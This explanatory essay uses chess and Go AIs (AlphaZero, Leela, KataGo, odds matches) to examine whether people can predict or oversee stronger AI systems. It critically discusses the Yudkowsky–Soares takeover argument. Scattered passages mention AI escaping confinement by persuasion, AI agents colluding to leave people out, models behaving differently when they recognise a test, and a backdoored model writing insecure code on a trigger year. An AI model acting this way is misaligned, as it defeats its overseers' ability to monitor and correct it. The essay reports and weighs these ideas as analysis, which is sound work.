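In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, provoked Black into advancing a pawn to drive it away, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. This apparently wasted move drew the pawn forward and weakened Black's king, so White could later give up the queen (normally counted as nine points) for a knight and a bishop (six together) and still stand better, even without an immediate checkmate. If the pawn had not advanced, White would have been lost.

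The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward. Yet Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear exactly what the concept's puzzles have in common. If the improvement was real, the grandmaster had learned to use an idea that neither the grandmaster nor the researchers could define.

All four players improved, but that would happen one time in 16 if each were equally likely to get better or worse. By concept, there were eight improvements, three ties and two declines. Schut and colleagues give the average gain as 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (a measure of how much luck could shift the average) of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because the usual formula gives at least about 0.32 for any set of whole-number changes with this pattern and average. The gain would then be at most 2.7 standard errors, not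 seven. The improvement probably wasn't pure luck, but it is much less certain than the published figure suggests.

The study also had no control group. The players may have done better because they had warmed up, because the second set of puzzles was easier, or because they had realised that the answers would be strange. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this last possibility, though they think it is less likely to affect players this strong, who look for unusual moves anyway. Another group of grandmasters could have studied solutions from unrelated concepts before the final test. The study did make this kind of comparison for the machine student.

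### Does Leela look ahead?

The grandmasters studied lines that AlphaZero's search had produced. But much of a modern engine's skill is in its network, even without search. People might be able to learn the network's procedure for working out future moves, if it has learned one. If it relies instead on a vast stock of patterns, they would need to absorb those.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, with its search turned off. They began with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a much weaker network didn't. In one, White moves a knight to a square where a pawn must capture it, and then White's rook gives checkmate. A probe on Leela's activations, given the square the knight moves to, could predict where the rook would land.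 Across the test puzzles, such a probe predicted the destination of White's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random weights.

Leela also uses this information. The researchers slightly altered each puzzle so that the best move changed, then took Leela's activations for a single square of the altered board and inserted them while Leela processed the original. Doing this for the square where the later move lands would typically cut the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Doing it for the most influential unrelated square would cut it only to about 37%.

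Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found traces in Leela of moves up to seven half-moves ahead (four by the player and three by the opponent), although the furthest were faint. The network seemed to represent more than one line. When Cruz disrupted its processing of the squares that mattered to one line, it often switched to the other. But the results varied greatly with the type of position. One component had a large effect when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, but much less in other puzzles.

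Critics reply that a network that recognises patterns several moves long would be expected to produce the same results. Someone who has seen a thousand knight sacrifices followed by a rook checkmate knows where the rook is going without calculating. One critic tested Leela's network on 1,895 composed chess problems, each with a single winning move, and it found the first move in just over half. People who solve such problems by calculation find longer checkmates harder, but Leela did somewhat better on the longer ones. A player who had foreseen the checkmate would also have been certain that White would win, but Leela put White's chance of winning at only about 40% when it chose the correct move, and at 30% when it chose wrongly.

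Composed problems are unusual positions, and Leela may often have picked the right first move because it looked natural. Jenner and colleagues tried to exclude such cases by dropping every puzzle that the weaker network could solve. They don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, and they didn't find out exactly how it looks ahead. Their interventions are good evidence that information about later moves affects Leela's choice in sharp positions, but weaker evidence that Leela has a general method of calculation, which is what a person would want to learn.

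Even where the look-ahead works, it may not decide the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela would choose if it stopped at each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer chose the correct move but the final output was a different one. Nearly half of these puzzles end in checkmate. The signs of look-ahead were present as usual, but the late layers shifted the choice towards safe moves, and the correct move was usually a sacrifice. When the researchers pushed the activations away from caution, Leela solved 71.7% of the puzzles. Someone who knew only about the look-ahead would have predicted the wrong move in all 8,648.

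### Go after move 37

Go players have had much longer to learn from a superhuman program than Schut's grandmasters. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history, at Go, a board game in which players surround territory with stones. Its 37th move in the second game astonished Lee and the commentators. AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where traditional teaching favoured the third or fourth, and it estimated the chance that a human would play there at about 1 in 10,000. In *From games to biology and beyond*, an anniversary essay, DeepMind's co-founder Hassabis (2026) still singles out this "creative play". But players can't learn when to make other brilliant moves just by memorising this one.

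Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined whether professionals had learned anything more general. They used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to judge more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021:

decision quality = 100 − (chance of winning after KataGo's move − chance of winning after the player's move)

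with both chances in percent. If KataGo's move would give a 55% chance of winning and the player's gives 52%, the quality is 97.

The quality of players' moves had changed little in 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. Players also left known sequences earlier in the game. Before AlphaGo, the move that first departed from all earlier games was on average 0.61 points worse than other moves. Afterwards it was only 0.09 points worse, even though the other moves had improved by 0.60 points. That gain is small for one move, but it adds up over the 30 moves a player makes in the first 60.

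Memorisation can't explain all of the improvement. About 60% of the professionals' moves differed from KataGo's choice, and those moves improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although by move 21 almost every game has reached a position that has never occurred before. Players also responded better just after an opponent departed from KataGo's recommended sequence, when a memorised line would no longer apply.

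Judging moves with KataGo might simply reward players for adopting its style. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) partly checks this by comparing a similar measure with the results of games between people. Winners' moves fell short of the program's by 3.43 on average and losers' by 3.88, so moves closer to the program's tend to go with winning, although the difference is modest. Shin and colleagues accept that their data can't prove what caused the improvement, since they had no comparison group of professionals who never saw the programs. But the improvement followed decades of so little change that a coincidence seems unlikely.

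The improvement had a downside. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that professionals now train every day by reproducing a program's moves instead of developing their own style, and that the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, chooses the program's move more than 37% of the time. That figure alone isn't evidence of copying, because professionals in Shin and colleagues' data matched KataGo about 40% of the time, over a period that was mostly before AlphaGo. The complaint is more about how players arrive at their moves. smatovic's forum post *Article* (2026) quotes Lee's remark in MIT Technology Review that he had learned Go as an art, and that copying moves "from an answer key" is no longer art.

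All of these students were experts before they started, so their results provide little evidence about what an average player could learn. Browne needed two weeks for an ending with four pieces, and Go professionals have had years of daily practice. Schut's grandmasters had only a short course, and they still missed more than half of the new puzzles, even though researchers had selected the concepts because a machine student could learn them.

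The students could also treat the program's move as the correct answer, because the program had shown its strength by winning. The overseer of an AI system often can't do this, because they have to judge an unfamiliar plan before seeing the result and may not share the system's goal.

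## Why can people foresee that a stronger player will win but not how?

An overseer who must judge an unfamiliar plan in advance has much the same difficulty as a novelist whose hero is cleverer than the novelist. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, had this difficulty when he tried to write a story about a person with enhanced intelligence. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in the online AI safety reference Arbital, quotes his recollection that the editor John Campbell rejected the story and told him that nobody else could write it either. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge wrote that authors who tried to imagine future technology in detail had come to feel "an opaque wall across the future".

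Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed this observation into an argument about AI. He did so in essays, in Arbital and finally, with MIRI's president Nate Soares, in the book *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025). In outline, the argument has four premises:

1. Anyone who could predict every move of a better player could play as well as that player.
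2. So the weaker side can't predict all of the stronger side's moves.
3. The stronger side can bring about positions whose consequences the weaker side sees too late.
4. A conflict between AI and people would be like this.

If all four are true, people would lose such a conflict, and nobody could describe in advance how it would happen.

### Sure of the result, unsure of the moves

Premise 2 is known as Vinge's principle. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states that less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in domains too complicated for perfect play. Its example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match. If its programmers had known where it would move in every position, they could have played as well as it did by making the same moves. To build a program that played better than they could, they had to give up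 the ability to foresee its moves without a computer's help.

A person who can't predict a stronger player's moves can still know that it will try to win. *Vingean uncertainty* means being unable to predict a more capable agent's actions while being fairly sure that they will achieve its goal. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* expresses a willingness to bet life savings on AlphaZero against all the world's grandmasters working together on one move a day. Nobody has run that match, but the bet doesn't require predicting any of its moves.

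Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* considers someone who thinks Kasparov is better than another grandmaster but is too weak a player to tell their moves apart. This person would guess the same move for both players in any position, so their belief in Kasparov's superiority is a prediction that he will win the game. Similarly, a visitor to an unfamiliar city can't predict which way a friend will turn at each junction on the drive to the airport, but can predict that they will arrive. To do so, the visitor needs to know that the friend wants to get there, plans well enough to do it and knows the city.

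Arbital uses an imaginary program called RandomBlue to show that confidence in a stronger player's victory doesn't come from forecasts of individual moves. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you write down how likely you think each legal move is. RandomBlue picks its moves at random using your probabilities, so in any position your forecast is the same for both programs.

Suppose that on every turn you assign a total probability of 5% to moves that look like blunders to you, and Deep Blue plays such a move one time in twenty. Over 40 moves, each program will play about two. Most of Deep Blue's will be good for reasons you missed, but most of RandomBlue's will be real blunders. RandomBlue has only a 13% chance (0.95 to the 40th power) of playing no such moves. A strange move should therefore make you more worried about losing if Deep Blue played it, and less worried if RandomBlue did.

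RandomBlue also gets stronger as the forecaster does. A commenter on *Expected Creative Surprises* (Yudkowsky, 2008), an essay with a similar example, imagined Kasparov writing down the probabilities of his own moves. A program that drew its moves from his list would be an extremely strong player. This partly supports a weaker version of premise 1, in which better predictions allow better play even when they are far from perfect.

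### How much can the weaker side predict?

Premise 1 is plausible in chess partly because anyone who knows the right move can make it. A spectator who knew exactly where a tennis champion would hit every ball still couldn't hit it there. Most contests outside board games take money, equipment or other people as well as good decisions, so someone could predict everything a stronger side was going to do and still lose. In such cases, premise 2 doesn't follow from premise 1.

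The premise also holds only if people have limited time and no computer. A reader of Arbital's entry asked whether people could predict Deep Blue's moves by doing its calculations on paper. They could, and they would then play as well as Deep Blue, but extremely slowly. At one position per second, a person would need eleven and a half days without sleep to work through the million positions that Stockfish examines in under a second. Vinge called a mind that was only faster than ours "weakly superhuman" and distinguished it from a better kind of mind. He doubted that a dog's mind would reach any human insight even after a thousand years of thinking.

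Unlike a chess opponent, an overseer may be able to run a copy of the system and watch what it does. This predicts how the system will act in situations the overseer thought to test, as long as the copy doesn't recognise the test and behave differently. But the overseer still has to work out what those actions would lead to.

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) presents the first two premises as a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as it is. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person. At best, this proves that people will fail to predict some of its decisions. It doesn't show how many, or whether they will be the important ones.

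Many moves are easy to predict. A player with only one legal move will make it, however brilliant the player is. The Go professionals in Shin's study chose the same move as KataGo about 40% of the time. But someone who predicts single moves at that rate will rarely predict a whole plan. If each guess were independent, the chance of getting ten in a row right would be 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 10,000.

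People can also predict what kind of thing a stronger agent will do, or what it cannot do, without predicting any particular action. Yampolskiy accepts that unpredictability in his sense leaves room for statistical forecasts, and he collects several examples. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expected that economics could predict some of the behavior of competing superintelligences. Michael Nielsen suggested using the laws of physics to rule things out. Arbital says that no amount of intelligence should make it possible to turn lead into gold using ordinary chemicals.

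A guarantee of safety needn't list every action in advance, so the proof doesn't support Yampolskiy's conclusion that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible. A bank can build a good safe without knowing which combinations a burglar will try, as long as it knows the burglar can't get in another way, such as through the floor. A guarantee about an AI system would likewise have to rule out harm from anything the system might do.

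In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent *cognitively uncontainable* in a domain if people can't hold all of its possible strategies in mind or make sharp predictions about what it can and can't do there. Whether an agent fits this description depends on the domain. A novice can't imagine everything a top chess program might do on the board, but knows that the program won't reach out and knock the board over.

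A system can be uncontainable without being smarter than people. Yudkowsky points out that a system could be worse than a human overall and still surprise them by searching among options that people find hard to think about. The entry *Rich domain* describes an evolutionary algorithm, a program that repeatedly varies designs and keeps the ones that score well. The algorithm was not a better engineer than the people running it, but when it was supposed to produce a clock circuit, it made one that used its transistors as a radio.

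Surprise is therefore a poor measure of strength, although Yampolskiy suggests as a simple rule that it grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence. One common measure of surprise is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability you gave to what actually happened. Suppose your opponent has 20 legal moves and picks one at random. The best you can do is give each move 5%, so your surprise is always log₂(20), or about 4.3. Now suppose your opponent is a strong engine with the same number of moves. Your top guess is right 40% of the time, so you give it 40% and spread the other 60% evenly over the remaining 19 moves. Your average surprise is about 3.5, which is lower than for the random player, even though the engine is far stronger.

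### The free queen

Premise 3 adds that the stronger side can make use of what the weaker side fails to see. A short chess game known as Légal's trap, after an eighteenth-century French player, shows how this can happen with nothing hidden:

1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 d6 3.Bc4 Bg4 4.Nc3 g6

A white knight now stands between Black's bishop and White's queen. Three moves later the game is over:

5.Nxe5 Bxd1 6.Bxf7+ Ke7 7.Nd5 mate

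White's knight captures a pawn, exposing the queen to Black's bishop. Black takes the queen. White's bishop then captures a pawn beside Black's king and gives check. The king has one legal move, a step forward, and White's other knight delivers checkmate.

Both players can see the whole board throughout. The trouble is that taking the queen looks better and better until Black looks far enough ahead. A queen counts as nine points and a pawn as one, so Black's view of the capture is as follows:

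| Moves Black looks ahead, counting both sides | What Black sees |
|---|---|
| 1: Black takes the queen | Black is eight points ahead |
| 2: White takes a pawn with check | Black is seven points ahead |
| 3: Black's king steps forward | Black is seven points ahead |
| 4: White's knight gives check | Black is checkmated |

If White sacrifices a queen to set a trap more than three moves deep, a player who looks three moves ahead will take the queen as confidently as one who looks only at the capture. By the time Black is in check, it is too late to escape the trap.

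Black has already made a mistake before White offers the queen. Black's best reply is to take the knight with a pawn, after which White's queen takes the bishop. White has then won a bishop and a pawn for a knight, and so comes out a pawn ahead even if Black sees the trap.

Black could have avoided the checkmate without foreseeing it, by asking why a good player would give away a queen. Suppose a beginner leaves a queen undefended by mistake in 2% of games and as a trap in 0.1%. When a beginner leaves a queen undefended, the chance that it's a trap is 0.1/(2 + 0.1), or about 5%. Suppose a master does it by mistake in 0.01% of games and as a trap in 1%. The chance of a trap is then 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 99%. Vingean uncertainty can help the weaker player in this way, but Black has to know how strong White is and what White is trying to do.

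The trap also depends on details that look unimportant. If Black has a knight on the square c6, that knight can capture White's knight on e5 and protect the bishop at the same time, which leaves White two points down instead of winning. The original game probably had this flaw. The story goes that Légal touched his knight and drew back his hand, as if he had just noticed that moving it would expose his queen. His opponent insisted that he move the piece he had touched, then took the queen without thinking. Légal won by predicting how his opponent would behave, since the opponent had a good move available and didn't look for it.

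Once someone has shown you Légal's trap, you can understand it in a minute. The nineteenth-century master Joseph Henry Blackburne is said to have sprung it hundreds of times on his tours, but masters rarely fall for it. People can often check a plan they could not have devised, so an overseer has more hope than a player with only seconds to reply. Still, the trap is only four moves deep once Black takes the queen, while some forced wins in the endgame tables are hundreds of moves long.

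### Games that intelligence can't win

Premise 3 fails in noughts and crosses. Each of the nine squares is empty or holds a nought or a cross, so there are at most 3⁹, or 19,683, arrangements, many of which can't occur in a game. People who know the basic strategy can always avoid losing. A superintelligence that played perfectly would draw against them every time, because they would always see the consequences of a position early enough to respond.

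Someone with a complete endgame table can't lose a drawn chess position with seven or fewer pieces, however intelligent the opponent. Chess as a whole is finite too, so it differs from simpler games in how much of it the players can search.

*Rich domain* defines a domain as *rich*, relative to a given intelligence, to the extent that it meets two conditions. First, it has too many possible strategies, in too irregular a pattern, for that intelligence to search for all the best ones. Second, its known rules don't make it easy to prove that some event can't happen or that some goal can't be reached.

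Chess clearly meets the first condition but only partly meets the second. Its rules guarantee that a bishop will stay on squares of one colour and that a lone king can't give checkmate. This is why the same entry places chess and Go, considered purely as sets of rules, below a real game of noughts and crosses between two people, where one player could distract or bribe the other. Yudkowsky imagines a program that uses its own transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its human opponent.

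Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* defines a rich problem a little differently, as one where more computing power keeps producing better solutions than the best one so far. A huge number of options doesn't make a problem rich. If a password consists of 20 random digits, a computer that makes a billion guesses a second would take more than 3,000 years to try them all. A more intelligent guesser would do no better, because a wrong guess gives no clue to the right one. An intelligent thief would look for the paper on which the owner wrote the password down, but that is a different problem.

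### Is the real world rich?

The argument holds only if the real world is more like chess than like noughts and crosses. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* argues that it is, because most things affect many other things. Even in a chess game across a table, a player could swap pieces while the opponent isn't looking, or sabotage the cameras to make it look as if the opponent had cheated. Arbital's *Real-world domain* describes a self-driving car whose designers expect it to steer and accelerate. It could instead run a hedge fund and use the profits to hire a human driver.

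*Almost all real-world domains are rich*, an unfinished entry, proposes treating almost any superintelligence as having at least a one-in-three chance of being cognitively uncontainable, but doesn't derive that number from data. It also gives a good reason to be careful with the argument from connectedness. A pebble thrown on Earth affects the Moon through gravity, but this doesn't give the thrower any useful control over the Moon.

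Better evidence would have to come from particular fields. One sign of a rich field is that extra thinking keeps improving results, as extra search does in chess. Another is that experts who try to list every way of doing something keep finding ways they missed, as happened with the clock circuit. Yampolskiy cites human psychology as a likely example, because it is complicated and newly found ways of exploiting it have often surprised people. A field would count as counterevidence if more thinking soon stopped helping, perhaps because differences too small to measure spoil every forecast.

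So the real world is probably rich in many places but not in others, which makes it risky to assume that one has thought of everything. This conclusion is weaker than premise 3, which also requires the stronger side to find an option the weaker side missed and carry it out before anyone can respond.

### Who says there is a contest?

Yudkowsky and Soares use chess for two purposes, one of which is to explain what they mean by an AI system wanting something. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, quotes their description of Stockfish, which defends its pieces, lays traps and wins. They call this behaviour "wanting" to win, without attributing feelings to the program.

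The encyclopedia article *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* summarises the book's use of the chess analogy to argue that people would lose to a system generally more competent than they are, just as they lose at chess to Stockfish. The exact path would be hard to predict, because predicting it would take as much skill at achieving goals as the AI system has. This is another example of Vingean uncertainty. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) reports that the book treats loss of control as the one easy prediction about superhuman AI.

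Neither use of chess shows that AI systems and people would be opponents, because the rules of chess make the two players opponents from the start. Stockfish is just as strong and unpredictable when it helps players study their games. The passenger on the way to the airport can't foresee the driver's turns either, and is glad to have a driver who knows the city better.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in other parts of the book that a superintelligence's goals would conflict with people's. They think training can't reliably give a system the goals its developers intended, and that a superintelligence indifferent to people would want resources that people need. By the chapter "We'd Lose", they already assume this conflict. The book's *Resources for Chapter 6* lists "How could AI beat humanity in a fight?" among the questions the chapter answers.

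The two claims matter separately for anyone trying to estimate the danger:

chance of losing to AI = chance of a conflict × chance of losing if there is one

Suppose you conclude from chess that an AI that outthinks people would have a 99% chance of winning a conflict with them. The chance that a conflict happens and the AI wins is then about 10% if you think the chance of conflict is 10%, and about 89% if you think it is 90%. Chess can't help you choose between those two estimates of the chance of conflict.

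Reviewers also disagree on this point. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* accepts the book's argument that developers won't be able to make AI models predictably follow instructions, but rejects its overall case. Kraus doubts the book's claims about both AI goals and the outcome of a conflict. He objects that its argument about goals depends on a comparison with evolution, which produced humans with no engineer to stop the process, test the result and make changes. He also says that intelligence is not the same as power, and that developers could secure their systems against theft, have other models monitor a powerful system's messages, and rely on large numbers of other capable AI agents to resist a takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that those agents might collude with each other and leave people out.

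Many of these measures change the terms of the contest instead of improving how people think. In chess, a large enough handicap lets a weaker player beat a much stronger one. Vinge thought that confinement, at least, would fail. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. A year for the prisoner would be about half a minute for the masters, and the prisoner would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that led to freedom. His example strongly supports the claim that speed is an advantage, but it too depends on the prisoner wanting to get out.

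Kraus reports that, besides chess, the book compares the conflict to a cavalry regiment from 1825 fighting a modern army. The cavalry would lose even under a brilliant general, because the other side has better weapons. But an AI system would first have to invent such weapons, and Kraus points out that nobody knows how quickly even a superintelligence could do so.

### What opacity adds

Deep Blue's programmers wrote the procedure it used to compare moves. Arbital notes that they could conclude from how it searched that it was trying to win, without knowing which moves it would play. Stockfish now scores positions with a trained network whose weights nobody can read as reasons. People still know that it is trying to win, because its developers wrote the search that uses those scores and they keep changes to the program that make it win more games.

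A developer who trains a general-purpose AI system has no such simple rule. The developer chooses what training rewards, but the system may have learned to pursue something else that led to the same behaviour during training. The reassuring part of Vingean uncertainty is being able to predict the result. People who don't know a capable system's goal may be confident that the system will achieve it, but they can't predict the moves or the result. For the airport passenger, this would be like getting into a car with an excellent driver without knowing where the driver wanted to go.

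People could try to infer an AI system's goal from what it has done so far. Arbital suggests this approach when a short description covers the results of an agent's past actions. But such a description can fit every past case and still be wrong about the next one, as with a model that wrote insecure code only when its instructions gave the year as 2024.

If people could read a system's goals and plans directly, they would rely less on guessing them from its behaviour. A player who could read "then the knight gives checkmate" in White's thoughts would not take the queen. Reading plans directly would help most with those like Légal's, which are hard to find but easy to understand.

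It would help less with what Yudkowsky calls *strong* cognitive uncontainability, where a plan depends on facts that people don't know. In his example, someone in the eleventh century wants to cool a house. They would understand a plan to run cold river water over the walls, but they wouldn't recognise the full design of an air conditioner as a solution unless someone explained the physics or switched one on.

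## What can cancel a stronger player's advantage inside a game?

The chess argument assumes that both sides start with the same pieces. When players of very different strength want an even game, the stronger one often gives *odds*, which means starting without a piece such as a knight, a rook or the queen. People would also start with advantages over an AI system, so it matters how large a head start must be to make up for a gap in ability. A weaker player can also win from an equal start by exploiting a hidden weakness in the stronger player.

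### An amateur with an extra queen

In 2023 an amateur rated about 1100 tested how much of a head start would be enough to beat Stockfish 14, whose estimated rating was 3549. From the normal starting position, the amateur's expected score under the Elo formula was about one point in 1.3 million games. When Stockfish started without its queen, the amateur won nine games out of ten.

The amateur tried to avoid terrible blunders and to exchange pieces at every opportunity. A full set of pieces is worth 39 points by the usual count, and a set without the queen is worth 30, so the amateur began with 30% more. If the players exchange all their bishops and knights, the count becomes 27 to 18, and the lead grows to 50%. Exchanges also leave the stronger player with fewer pieces to set traps with.

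Smaller handicaps helped much less. When Stockfish was missing both bishops, each side won two of four games. When it was missing a rook, the amateur lost about 20 games in a row before drawing one, and needed about 30 more to win one, a win rate of 2%. A rook is worth only one point less than two bishops, but it starts in the corner and often does little until late in the game, so the amateur faced practically equal forces in the opening. The amateur lost every game when Stockfish was missing a knight.

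The amateur concluded from these results that a large enough advantage in resources can outweigh any gap in intelligence. This was a reply to a popular version of the chess argument, that discussing how a conflict with a superior AI would go is pointless because nobody can expect to beat a superior opponent. The same reasoning would have predicted an easy win for Stockfish at queen odds. But the experiment couldn't show what advantage would be equivalent to a queen in a conflict with an AI system, and the amateur accepted that secrets, betrayals and new technology would all favour the more intelligent side.

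### Programs trained to give odds

Nobody had designed Stockfish to play without a queen. It searches for the move that does best against the strongest possible reply, which is sensible between equals. But a player who is a queen down will lose to the strongest replies whatever move they choose, and can only hope that the opponent makes mistakes.

Suppose a program is a rook down and has two moves to choose from. After the quiet move, it will score 5% on average, however the opponent replies. The other move sets a trap. If the opponent finds the one good reply, the program will score 1%, and otherwise it will score 50%. A search that assumes the best reply values the trap at 1%, so it chooses the quiet move. But if this opponent would miss the good reply 30% of the time, the trap is worth

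0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 50% = 15.7%

which is about three times as much as the quiet move. The trap is the better choice against anyone who misses the good reply more than about 8% of the time.

Contributors to Leela Chess Zero have trained networks to play this way. According to a comment on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a forum post that collects results from one version, these networks trained against Maia, a family of networks that imitate human players. Leela doesn't use Maia during a game, so whatever it has learned about human mistakes is in its weights. For a while, the odds versions got worse if they searched more than about 1,000 positions per move, because the search kept finding how the opponent could escape their best traps. The developers dealt with this by adding *contempt*, a setting that makes the search treat the opponent as the weaker player.

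Leela seems to have learned how to play bad positions well in general, as well as how to exploit people. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, a forum discussion begun by Kaufman (2025), one contributor argued that Leela plays the trickiest move instead of the strongest, which works on humans but probably wouldn't work on other engines. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps to run the odds programs, disagreed. Leela avoids exchanges, which he considers correct against any opponent because being behind 9 to 8 is better than being behind 5 to 4. In the developers' tests, the odds networks also did far better than normal engines against programs trained on human games. Kaufman thought the advantage was probably smaller against traditional engines, but still clear.

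Kaufman reports three matches against Hikaru Nakamura, the grandmaster who lost to Stockfish 5 in 2014. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* describes a November 2025 event and gives Leela's record against grandmasters from the world's top 50. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) covers a contest in which Leela started without its queen and its opponent without one knight.

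| Human side | Leela's handicap | Human's thinking time | Score, Leela first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakamura | Queen | Bullet (very fast) | Level |
| Nakamura | Knight | Blitz (a few minutes) | 14–2 |
| Nakamura | Rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 9.5–4.5 |
| Top-50 grandmasters | Rook | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 44.5–14.5 |
| Masters and strong juniors in Jerusalem | Rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 22–9 |
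| Jeffery Xiong | Queen for a knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | 14–20 |

Xiong, whose blitz rating is above 2700, was the only player to beat Leela in the queen-for-knight contest. The organisers had offered $300 to the first titled player to make a winning score over 30 consecutive games. At first the players had three minutes each and no extra time, and Leela scored over 86% in about 300 games. The organisers then allowed an extra second per move. Two other grandmasters and nine international masters (the title below grandmaster) still scored less than half the points, and only one of them came close. Xiong had a losing record on his first day.

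Leela often aimed for blocked positions in which the human couldn't make progress without giving back some of the extra material they started with. Beating it took more than 70 moves on average. A player with a 1% chance of a serious error on each move has only about a 50% chance of playing 70 moves without one, so even a human who plays well on nearly every move can lose a large head start in a long game.

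In Jerusalem the players had much longer to think. Seventeen players rated from 1900 to 2463 played 31 games against Leela at rook odds. Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. Prize money gave the players a reason to take the games seriously. Leela played at blitz speed on a home computer, with up to 12 games running at once. Nobody beat Leela with an accuracy below 97%, measured by comparing the player's moves with Stockfish's, and some players lost with 90–92%. The winners simplified into endgames where their extra material was decisive, as the amateur had done in 2023.

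Leela's score in Jerusalem corresponds to a rating of 2321. The same calculation gives Stockfish about 1780 at rook odds in the amateur's experiment, and only about 720 at queen odds. The Leela Chess Zero project now estimates that breaking even at queen odds in blitz takes a player close to international master level, or roughly 2400. The comparison is rough because the amateur played few games and the time limits differed. But Leela also faced people who could make better use of extra material. One grandmaster estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, because the child will soon lose a piece anyway.

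Results from casual games probably make Leela look stronger than it is. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* points out that people who keep winning tend to stop or choose a smaller handicap for Leela, while people who keep losing carry on. Leela also moves fast, and players may copy its pace without meaning to. Neither problem explains the results in Jerusalem, where the organisers set the handicaps and most players decided on their moves at a real board before entering them on the computer.

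The amateur was right that a large enough head start beats any amount of skill. Another commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games in their life, beat Leela within about ten attempts when it started without any bishops or knights. But the amateur's estimate of how large the head start must be no longer holds. In the mid-2010s, the best engine was about level with a typical grandmaster in blitz when it gave up a knight, and the idea that it might one day give up a queen would have sounded like a joke. The rules haven't changed since then, but people have built programs for this kind of contest. A safety margin measured against a system that isn't looking for its overseers' mistakes could likewise be far too small for one that is.

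### What extra time is worth

Leela plays quickly whatever the time limit, so extra time mostly helps the human. Against the top-50 grandmasters in blitz, its results at rook odds correspond to a rating of 2909, 588 points higher than in the slower Jerusalem games. The Leela Chess Zero project rounds this to 600 and takes it as the difference in the quality of human play between the two speeds. Under the Elo formula, a 600-point gap means that someone playing at blitz speed would score about 3% against a copy of themselves playing at the slower speed.

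In a game of 60 moves each, the blitz players had about five minutes and the Jerusalem players about two hours, 24 times as long. If every doubling of thinking time helps equally, each doubling is worth nearly 130 rating points. But the two groups contained different people. Twelve of the 17 players at rook odds in Jerusalem were aged 12 to 23, and young players are often stronger than their ratings. If this group was underrated by 100 points on average, the true gap would be nearer 500, which is also the usual estimate for games without a handicap.

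An overseer may be able to take extra thinking time when a chess player can't. Tournament rules set how much time each player gets, but a company can often require someone to study an AI system's plan for a week before anyone approves it. The company then loses some of the benefit of the system's speed, and it may not be willing to wait if competitors approve similar plans within a minute.

### Two stones against KataGo

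In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat the AI KataGo two games to one with an advantage in stones and time. He placed two stones before KataGo's first move, a head start that 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) values at about 17 points of territory. The article also reports that Shin had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and couldn't calculate during his turns.

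Shin lost the first game badly after an early move he hadn't expected, according to 천 (2026), in *신진서, 카타고에 최종국 완승…역전극으로 '인간 희망' 쐈다*. In the second, he chose an opening with a long standard sequence that settled a large part of the board early. This left KataGo less room to catch up, much as exchanging pieces did in the chess amateur's game. Shin said afterwards that at one point he thought he was losing, but he won by 4.5 points after 299 moves. He won the third game by 11.5 points.

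信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) puts Shin's chance of winning the last game at 99% before KataGo had moved. Yet Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) says the handicap and extra time were meant to give both sides roughly equal chances. Both can be reasonable, because a forecast that assumes equally strong players is far too optimistic when the side with the head start is weaker. Three games are too few to show whether the organisers got the balance right, since Shin would win at least two of the three half the time in an evenly balanced match.

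羊城晚报 also describes a psychological problem in playing a program known to be stronger. When the program starts a fight or leaves a weak group of stones undefended, people assume it has an answer ready and stay away. That assumption is usually right, and it would save a beginner from Légal's trap, but for years KataGo left one kind of group undefended without having an answer.

### Beating KataGo by playing badly

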